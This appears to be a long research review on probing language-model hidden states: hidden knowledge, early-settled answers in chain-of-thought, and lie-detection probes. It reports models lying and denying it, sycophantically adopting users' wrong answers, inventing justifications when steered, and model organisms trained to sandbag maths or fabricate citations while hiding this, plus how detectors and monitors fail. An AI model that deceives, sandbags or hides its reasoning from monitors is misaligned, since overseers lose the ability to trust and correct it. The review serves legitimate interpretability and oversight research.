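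Qwen3-0.6B's logic results mostly reflected miscalibration, with a little concealment. To check whether the method could also produce a negative result, the researchers built a test in which the proposed answer alone gave no clue to whether it was correct. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The task is to determine whether the ant ends at a given position. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so right and wrong answers had the same distribution. A probe given only the proposed position scored 0.50.

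Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so both carried almost no signal. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

The results on short paths fit poorly with the paper's main conclusion that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. On these paths, the probe scored 0.20 above chance and the margin only 0.09, so the margin missed more than half of the signal. How much stays hidden evidently depends on the task, at least in a model this small.

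Moving a threshold also can't help when the model ties its verdict to the wrong label. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement, with an AUROC of 0.03.

### Part threshold, part something else

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, found a similar failure with three possible answers, "true", "false" and "unknown". Qwen3.5-9B scored "unknown" highest on 999 of 1,000 logic problems with unfamiliar vocabulary. The researchers added one fixed bonus to the score for "true" and another to the score for "false". They chose the bonuses so that the three answers came up equally often on a separate set of problems, which didn't require knowing the right answers. In one problem whose answer was "true", "unknown" originally scored 2.40 higher than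 "true". The bonus of 3.25 put "true" 0.85 ahead, while "false", with a bonus of only 1.55, stayed last.

With the two bonuses, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.2%. The bonuses were the same for every problem, so they couldn't have supplied the answer to any particular one. A linear probe reached 83.0%, still about 23 points higher.

Yan, Wang and Pan conclude that many apparent failures of reasoning are failures of expression. The recovered points support this, but the remaining gap is harder to interpret because the probe was trained on 2,000 problems with labelled answers. The probe might be detecting a verdict in the hidden state that the scores don't reflect, or it might be combining clues there that the model never combines.

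### Letters, sentences and popular misconceptions

On multiple-choice questions, the result depends on how researchers read the model's choice. Cloze scoring measures how probable each option's words are after the question, so it penalises unusual phrasing. Lettered scoring shows the model all the options and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared hidden states with cloze scoring, which picks the answer the model gives the highest probability, in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 questions to get a direction, then chose the option whose state lay furthest along it. This method was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than cloze scoring on science and general-knowledge questions, and 38 to 52 points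 more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, let the models see labelled options, as in lettered scoring. The hidden states then had little advantage on exam questions but a large one on TruthfulQA. They trained one linear probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the first probe was than the model's own choice:

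| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Science exam (ARC-Challenge) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Social sciences (MMLU) | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Humanities (MMLU) | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| School maths (GSM8k) | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| Age stereotypes (BBQ) | +9.3 | +29.3 |

If these models' hidden states routinely held more factual knowledge than their output probabilities show, the gap should be large on the exam questions, but it is close to zero. The gaps in the last two rows may come from something other than factual knowledge. In the BBQ tests, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions, but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the probe. Adding a fixed bonus to the score for "undetermined" might correct this bias, but Park and colleagues compared the probe only with the model's uncorrected choices.

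TruthfulQA's labels reward rejecting the popular answer, so a probe trained on them can learn that attitude as well as the facts. Armstrong and colleagues found that in two of three models, the direction for TruthfulQA was nearly perpendicular to the direction for science questions, and the science direction didn't help with TruthfulQA. This suggests that the probe's 20-point advantage on TruthfulQA doesn't come from detecting truth in general.

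Park and colleagues also edited the middle states so that the part predicting the model's choice matched the part predicting the right answer. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. This shows that the model's later layers respond to the edit, but not that the model already held the right answer, because the edit inserts the prediction of a probe trained on the benchmark's answers. When Qwen wrote its own answers instead of choosing from options, the same method raised its accuracy by only 2.5 points.

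### Would another model's states do as well?

Another test is whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own knowledge that an outsider couldn't work out. Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe could predict mistakes just by detecting hard questions. In experiments where models wrote out their conclusions, Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best baseline without them, and made predictions worse on questions about obscure subjects.

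*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of probe that predict whether a given model will answer a question correctly. A self-probe uses that model's own hidden states, and a peer probe uses another model's states for the same question. Both use the state at the end of the question, before any answer appears in the text. The models tested were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

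On full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage over peer probes. But on about 80% of the factual questions, a model and its peer were either both right or both wrong, so information in the peer's hidden states about whether it would be right was also a good guide to whether the other model would be. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Self-probes then did better than peer probes on all three sets of factual questions for all three models, but no better on two sets of maths problems.

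The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%, which is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

(AUROC of self-probe − AUROC of best peer probe) / (1 − AUROC of best peer probe)

If the best peer probe scores 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the result is 5%. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter peer, the three smaller models had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The paper's figures imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, so they had some private information but could hardly predict which model was right.

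The advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable from around layer 10 to 15, and grew with depth. This pattern would make sense if the advantage reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact, which depends on what that model has learned. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself, which any model can read. But a sign that the model has retrieved a fact is different from the fact itself, so this result doesn't show that the hidden states contained right answers that the model failed to give.

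### Why the results differ

A misplaced threshold, Villuri and colleagues' main explanation, can't account for the gap in *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the answers' scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. Both studies also compared probes with a model's judgement of a proposed answer, so the difference between them isn't just one of recall versus recognition.

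The tasks also differ in how much obscure knowledge they require. Everything needed to judge a deduction is in the prompt, and the models were good at it once they reached 4 billion parameters. The facts in *Inside-Out* were so obscure that the models' top answers were right only about a fifth of the time. A weak memory of such a fact might affect the hidden state without changing the output scores much, and a trained probe could detect it. The exam questions in Park and colleagues' tests are better known and come with the options listed, so a probe would have less to add.

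A weak baseline may also explain some of the gap in *Inside-Out*. P(True) compared the scores of the letters A and B, which stood for "correct" and "incorrect". Villuri and colleagues saw that letters can misrepresent a verdict that the words YES and NO express well, so the choice of labels could account for part of the gap in Mistral and Gemma. Running P(True) again with words, or training a small classifier on a few hundred output scores, would show how much of the gap remains.

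A model might still be able to give an answer that it never wrote in Gekhman and colleagues' tests, because they sampled from a single prompt with no room for reasoning. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without using hidden states. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%.

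Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems available only from a model's internals. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning also produced correct answers that repeated sampling without reasoning did not.

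## Is the answer settled before the model writes out its reasoning?

A model's chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so its answer can also be settled long before it finishes writing. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might write three paragraphs comparing Sydney with Canberra, even though its hidden states at the first word already indicate its final answer.

Researchers use three methods to test whether the answer is settled early. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer immediately. They also train a probe to predict the model's final answer from the hidden states up to that point. Finally, they show the unfinished text to another model, called a monitor, and ask whether it reveals an answer yet. If forced answering or the probe gives the final answer well before the monitor can, the model had the answer available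 before its text revealed it.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They took easy questions from a cleaned-up version of MMLU, an exam that mostly tests recall, and hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

Ordinary linear probes scored near chance, because the state at an arbitrary token in a long text rarely holds the final answer. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each position so far and predict the answer from the weighted mix of states.

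On the easy questions, both the probes and forced answering predicted the model's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up only later. On the hard questions, all three methods started low and improved gradually. To measure the contrast, the researchers compared how fast the probe and the monitor gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A value of zero means they gained at the same rate:

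| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is very clear in R1 and weaker in GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. In one case, R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, and the probe predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. The researchers offer a plainer explanation than pretence, which is that training rewards these models for right answers but not for being brief or for stating a conclusion as soon as they reach it.

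Other early answers did not last. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that fits Python 2. R1's text then pointed out the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to another option. Across the easy questions, R1's text still showed backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% otherwise.

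How easy a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the test on smaller models trained to imitate R1, and the probes were less accurate at the start of the reasoning. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy started near chance.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. After the researchers filtered out brief changes, the answer on about half of the multiple-choice questions never differed from the one the model gave with no reasoning.

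The remaining text can still be useful. A model that checks a correct first answer will end with the same answer, but it might have changed that answer if the check had failed, as it did on the Python question. Researchers have to alter the later reasoning to find out whether it affects the answer.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Many models can call tools, such as a search engine, and must decide when to do so. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict that decision in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. At the last position before the reasoning began, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on both sets of test requests.

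This may be partly because the decision can be predicted from the requests themselves. In some of them, no available tool fits what the user wants, and a probe could detect that mismatch in the prompt before the model has decided anything. The decision read before the reasoning also matched the one read at the end in just over 80% of cases, so in the rest the model may have changed its decision while reasoning.

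The probes' accuracy dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty. But the model may not have lost any information, since attention heads at later positions can still read it from the end of the prompt.

They also steered the models along the difference between the average states before each of the two decisions. According to the paper's abstract, this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction of similar size flipped none.

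In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other models judged how the steered reasoning differed from the original. In one of the two test sets, they agreed on 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of those, Qwen had invented facts or intentions to support the call, and in the other five it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it.

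The written reasoning can therefore justify a choice that something else caused. The experiment doesn't establish that the choice was fixed before the reasoning started, because the researchers applied the direction both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Steering only at the last token of the prompt would test whether the choice was fixed by then.

### A sudden jump in confidence

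Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model's answer settles. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. With p_i for the confidence after sentence i, the jump at that sentence is

Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

The commitment boundary is the sentence at which the model's confidence jumps the most. In an invented example, a model's confidence is 20% before any reasoning, and 25%, 30%, 85% and 90% after the first, second, third and fourth sentences. The boundary is the third sentence, where confidence jumps 55 points.

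The largest jump in confidence is usually sharp, and confidence stays high afterwards. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The existence of a boundary is not itself a finding, because every piece of reasoning has a largest jump. The jump's position depended mainly on the model. It came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the questions.

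Scalena and colleagues excluded every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would have removed most of the easy recall questions that produced the most striking results in *Reasoning Theater*. So even on problems where reasoning helps, these models often write much more text after the point where they would already give their final answer.

Before the boundary, some models assigned high probability to answers that they later replaced. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, these temporary answers had an average probability of 69%. A monitor that treated the first confident answer as final would have been wrong in these cases.

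To test whether the reasoning after the boundary affects the answer, the researchers corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. They describe the later reasoning as epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

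That conclusion is too strong. When half of the later numbers were corrupted, the model changed its answer 28% of the time, so it was still using that part of the text. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because when they corrupted the earlier part, they removed everything after the boundary, which left the model no chance to correct the errors.

### The final answer or the next word?

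When a model reasons in writing about several options, it names them. Just before it writes "Sydney" in "It could be Sydney", its state must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe that reads "Sydney" there might be detecting the next word instead of the model's conclusion.

To separate the next candidate a model would name from its final answer, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a probe to predict each from the same hidden states. The models wrote out their reasoning on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. The researchers read the state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, and only where the model had not yet named the right one. They used only puzzles that the model went on to solve, so the next candidate and the final answer always differed.

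| Model | Next candidate | By chance | Final answer | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

In Qwen, the probes identified the next candidate almost perfectly but barely detected the final answer. Sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote its answer in the conclusion, the probe for the final answer was right 18% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A researcher who measured only that last position might conclude that the model had already settled on its answer, when it was just about to write the word.

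To check that the probe could have found a weak signal, Han and colleagues added a trace of the right answer's representation to Qwen's states. At a thirtieth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 24.9%. The model could still have held the answer in a form that this probe doesn't detect.

When Qwen was about to name one candidate, they also replaced its state with the one from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The researchers treat this test as exploratory, but it suggests that the signal for the next word controls that word and has little influence on the final answer.

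They then found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B, using MMLU questions and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe for the final answer scored 63 percentage points above its baseline, while the probe for the next option scored only 23 points above. Even before the text had mentioned any option, the probe for the final answer scored 40 points above the baseline. So on easy questions, the answers that probes detect early do not just reflect upcoming words.

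The model, task, probe and positions all differed between the two experiments, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes didn't train properly. The task seems the most likely reason the results differed. Llama did no better than chance when it had to solve the puzzles without reasoning, so there was probably no final answer for a probe to read early in the text. By contrast, a model can often recall the answer to an exam question straight away.

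### Answers that come and go

In Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the task was addition, which a model can sometimes do at once and sometimes step by step. Two versions of Olmo-3-7B, from different stages of its training, added pairs of two- or four-digit numbers. With no written reasoning, they got 99% and 98% of the sums right. Dalton then gave them part or all of a chain of thought and made them answer:

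| Reasoning supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 98% to 99% |
| First two-thirds | 17% to 22% |
| All of it | 89% to 96% |

The models could give the right answer before reasoning, mostly couldn't in the middle, and could again at the end. In a related test on four- and six-digit sums, Dalton counted an answer as settled at a given point only if it was right there and at every later point checked. Halfway through the reasoning, the answer was settled in at most 18.8% of runs in any condition.

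The models' states may still have contained the answer. A model interrupted in the middle of a sum, just after the text has dealt with one column, may write a partial result. Forced answering measures what a model is likely to write after an interruption, which can differ from what its states contain.

Probes have the opposite weakness, because they can detect information in a model's states without giving a way to control it. Dalton trained probes to detect whether a column of the sum would receive a carried 1. At the end of the prompt they were 71% to 74% accurate, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. But pushing the states along the probe's direction did not make the models calculate as if the carry had changed. A more flexible method, which learned which part of the state to swap between two sums, produced the expected answer in at most 12.5% of cases.

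Dalton concludes that an answer a probe can read early may not be one the model currently prefers or will keep. This warning applies best to claims based only on a probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, the answers the model gave when forced to answer early agreed with the probes on easy questions from the start, so the model did prefer those answers at that point. Dalton's probes also read carries, not final answers.

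### Agreement that builds up

If a user suggests a wrong answer, a reasoning model might settle on agreeing before it writes anything, or come to agree while writing out its reasoning. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) tested this on four reasoning models of up to 8 billion parameters, using science questions that the models could normally answer. Before the questions came a conversation that gave the models a reason to side with the user.

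In one conversation, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. They then asked what happens where tectonic plates meet, and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and said it was leaning towards the user's answer. The logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by that of the user's answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4.

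Duszenko looked for such turning points by having the models continue their reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the Llama-based model, anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way into the reasoning.

Probes for sycophancy had a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the anchor. Duszenko describes the end-of-prompt figures as close to chance and concludes that the prompt does not determine the outcome. The conclusion is reasonable, but "close to chance" fits only the Llama-based model, at 55%. Probes on the other three models scored 63% or more, so those models' states already contained some information about whether they would give in. Sampling also added some randomness to the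 models' output, which no probe at the end of the prompt could predict.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* reports a similar mixture in three models without special training in reasoning. When the prompt contained a suggested answer, the last layer already leaned towards it before the model wrote its first token, but this could change as the model reasoned. When an authority figure suggested a wrong answer, Qwen-2.5-7B abandoned 84% of its right answers if it answered directly and 21% if it reasoned first. But for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first raised the figure from 16% to 25%.

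### Belief, plan or guess?

An answer that researchers can read before the model finishes writing out its reasoning might be a guess, a plan or a belief. A guess is what the model would say if it had to answer at that point. A plan is an answer the model is already set to give, and it shapes the text the model writes before giving it. A belief is something the model takes to be true, whatever it is going to say.

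It is safest to call most of the early answers described here guesses. On easy questions the guess is usually right and the model usually keeps it, but R1 dropped its first answer on the Python question, and gpt-oss-20b dropped many of its temporary answers in mathematics. The steered tool calls look more like plans, since the reasoning changed to fit the choice, but the researchers kept steering the model throughout.

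Researchers could distinguish a guess from a plan by leaving the early state alone, inserting a sound argument against the early answer into the reasoning, and letting the model continue. The model should abandon the early answer if it was a guess, but keep it and produce reasoning that gets around the argument if it was a plan. Researchers could also change only the state before the reasoning and check whether the final answer changes accordingly.

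Neither test would identify a belief, because the attention probes in *Reasoning Theater* and the similar probe that Han and colleagues used both learned to predict the model's own final answer. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, Han and colleagues' probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the right answer 12% of the time. The model may have believed those wrong answers, so this doesn't rule out a belief, but the probe can't be used to find the right answer when the model is wrong.

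To separate what a model believes from what it plans to say, researchers need a case where the two differ, such as a lie. They could tell a reasoning model to name the wrong capital of Australia. Before it starts to reason, they could check whether a truth probe scores "Canberra" above "Sydney" while the model, if forced to answer immediately, says "Sydney". None of these experiments on early answers did this.

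### Reasoning that leaves no text

These distinctions would matter more if models came to need less written reasoning. Results from the smaller imitations of R1 hint that they will, since the answer was readable earlier in the larger models. If they do, questions that now require a page of working would become easy in the sense used here, and a monitor that reads only the text would get less information from it.

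The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has examined more generally how oversight could weaken. In *Loss of Oversight*, which draws partly on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues consider three tasks that may become harder: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. Readings of hidden states could help with all three.

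Most of the probes in these experiments look for a final answer or a yes-or-no decision, which a forced answer often reveals just as well. To reveal more than a forced answer does, probes would have to find something else, such as the model's intermediate steps. When a model works through a problem without writing, those steps exist only in its layers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify the unspoken "Mars" before it could answer "red".

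## Can middle-layer signals show that a model is lying?

A researcher who suspects that a model is lying when it says "Sydney" can test its hidden states with two kinds of probe. A truth probe is meant to detect whether the model represents the statement as false, while a deception probe is meant to detect whether the model is trying to deceive.

A deception probe and a truth probe should sometimes disagree. Suppose a model monitors a building, and when someone asks about a break-in there, it replies only that the building has frequent power cuts. If that is true but the model says it to hide the break-in, the deception probe should flag the reply and the truth probe should not. If a model writes a villain's false line in a play, only the truth probe should flag it, because the line deceives nobody.

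Truth probes and deception probes differ in their training labels. Researchers train a truth probe on sentences labelled true or false, and a deception probe on behaviour labelled honest or dishonest, even if the words are the same in both cases.

### The Apollo probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They gave a model the same factual sentences with an instruction to be honest and again with an instruction to be dishonest. They then trained a linear probe to identify the instruction from the model's middle-layer states, excluding the states at the last few words of each sentence. Because the words were identical under both instructions, the probe could not rely on whether the sentences were true.

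The probe was tested on Llama 3.3 70B in settings that included role-play scenes where a character has a reason to deceive someone, and the simulated stock trader that hides an insider tip from its manager. The probe scores every token of a reply and averages the scores, so although it reads a layer before the output layer, it needs the finished reply to produce its final score. In the reported results, AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest replies.

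The training pairs leave it unclear whether the probe learned to detect deception or only the instruction to be dishonest. A state that follows the word "dishonest" may differ from one that follows "honest" whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt this probe, it reached its best validation score as early as layer 4 of 80. A model is unlikely to have planned a lie by then, but it could easily have encoded the instruction. Their main tests used layer 22, and the probe still failed when an honest and a false answer shared a persona prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a direct test in which probes could tell the instructions apart even when the reply contained no claim that could be true or false, but did not rank the model's actual lies consistently.

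*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that probes detect intent rather than content. Probes for Gemma 2 9B were trained on short factual sentences and tested on ten deception datasets. The choice of sentences explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance. But that choice would also make little difference if the probes detected only the instruction.

### A mistake in the threshold

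Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe classifies a reply by its average token score, so the threshold should be the average that 1% of honest replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the honest replies and used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the share of lies caught on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

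Detection fell, so the corrected threshold must be stricter. A few short honest replies with high scores could explain this. Suppose 98 honest replies have 300 tokens each and low scores, and two have five tokens each and high scores. The two short replies contribute only 10 of the 29,410 tokens, so they hardly affect the pooled threshold, but the probe would flag both of them, which is 2% of honest replies rather than 1%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught.

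### One lie in a thousand messages

Even the corrected figure may sound good enough for practical use. Whether it is depends on how common lies are. Suppose a model sends 100,000 messages and one in every thousand is a lie:

| | Messages | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 73.2% | 73 |
| Honest messages | 99,900 | 1% | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,072 |

Only 73 of the 1,072 alarms, about 7%, are real. The original 96% detection rate would raise that share to about 9%, so the correction makes little difference here. The false-alarm rate matters much more. It would have to fall to about 0.07% for half the alarms to be real at 73.2% detection.

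A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but it also misses more lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. (The probe read one model's states as it processed transcripts of another model's behaviour, so it could detect only what the transcripts gave away.)

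A detector can still be useful when only about 7% of its alarms are real. A reviewer who checked the 1,072 flagged messages would find 73 of the 100 lies without reading the other 98,928 messages. But an alarm alone would be a poor reason to conclude that the model had lied.

### When the test models may not be lying

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies, some prompted and some trained into the model. Apollo-style probes had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many of its settings, as did an older method that involves asking the model unrelated questions after a suspected lie.

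These scores are hard to interpret because a lie detector should score poorly if the model isn't lying. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of one setting, in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, demands a single letter, and says that the right answer will help them make a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter but then openly explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so it wasn't trying to deceive the user. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the setting less heavy-handed.

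The labels in that setting are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's replies. That model disagreed with the key on 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

Smith and colleagues' wider objection is that a model being tested may not believe the opposite of what it says, because it may be answering by reflex, playing a role or have changed its belief. For example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a prompt that casts the model as a stock-trading bot called Alpha, and the model may treat the whole scene as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was likely to have written prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. High scores are therefore as ambiguous as low ones, because a probe might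 score well by detecting fiction rather than lying.

As a control, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trains a fresh probe on half of each dataset and tests it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds where a general detector fails, the states differ between the two groups of replies and the general detector missed the difference. But that difference may have nothing to do with lying.

### Thirty-one models and four detectors

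Cooney and colleagues tried to fix both problems, by testing detectors on far more models and by training models whose beliefs they could check. They compared four detectors:

- *The chain-of-thought judge.* GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and answer, but not its system prompt, and grades from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the model lied. A grade of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- *The Apollo probe*, retrained for each model.
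- *The Did-You-Lie probe.* The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read its hidden state at the "yes" or "no". They trained this probe on runs where the model was honest, lied and then confessed, or lied and then denied it.
- *Unrelated questions.* The researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer, and a small classifier looks for a pattern in the model's scores for "yes" and "no". It doesn't use hidden states.

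They set the thresholds of the last three so that each flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked the model each question twice more, once with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and once with one of 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. The 31 models had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

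The trend is only approximate. On Kimi K2.6, the most capable of the 31 models, the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.73. Both did better on the weaker Qwen 3.5 27B, at 0.95 and 0.93. The judge's trend also depends on whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't, and 0.92 or more on most models that do.

### Lies instilled by training

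The 13 model organisms came from training seven hidden behaviours into each of two Qwen models. One of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently enough to use. Some organisms secretly acted on the user's gender. Others fabricated citations about AI safety, deliberately failed maths questions written in English, or steered users away from harming animals. Each organism reasoned openly about its behaviour but denied it in its answer.

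To train one, the researchers wrote a secret system prompt describing the behaviour and had the model follow it on about 2,000 questions. Another model tidied up the transcripts, and the researchers then trained the first model on them without the system prompt. In the tests, they kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour.

The table gives median scores for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning:

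| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop in performance comes from where the threshold was set. The Apollo probe still scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but with a threshold set on ordinary text, it told them apart hardly better than guessing. Moving the threshold might recover some of the loss, but an auditor would need labelled lies from the suspect model to know where to move it.

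To test whether training caused the remaining failures, Cooney and colleagues put the secret instructions about gender back into the system prompt of an untrained Qwen model. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, so these two detectors miss this kind of lie whether it comes from training or from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained versions seems to come from the training.

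The chain-of-thought judge reached 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. The judge would have much less evidence if a model's reasoning didn't reveal its belief.

### Better probes on the same models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) got much better results on the seven behaviours with more training data and a larger probe. The team collected 163,016 conversations, half of which ended in a statement that earlier text showed to be false. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks if it was accurate. Their main probe is a small neural network that reads six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, at every token of the last exchange.

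Its median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Linear probes trained on the same data, but reading only one of the four deeper layers at a single token, had medians of 0.74 to 0.86. Much of the gain therefore came from combining layers and tokens.

In that comparison, the model's written reasoning, which mentioned the hidden goal, was still in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed it, asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's readings for "Yes" and "No". Over eight organisms, including one of their own, the median AUROC was 0.91, and the probe detected 40% of lies at 2% false alarms. The model's own scores for "Yes" and "No" did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of lies detected. So on average, those two scores were about as informative about the lies as the layers were.

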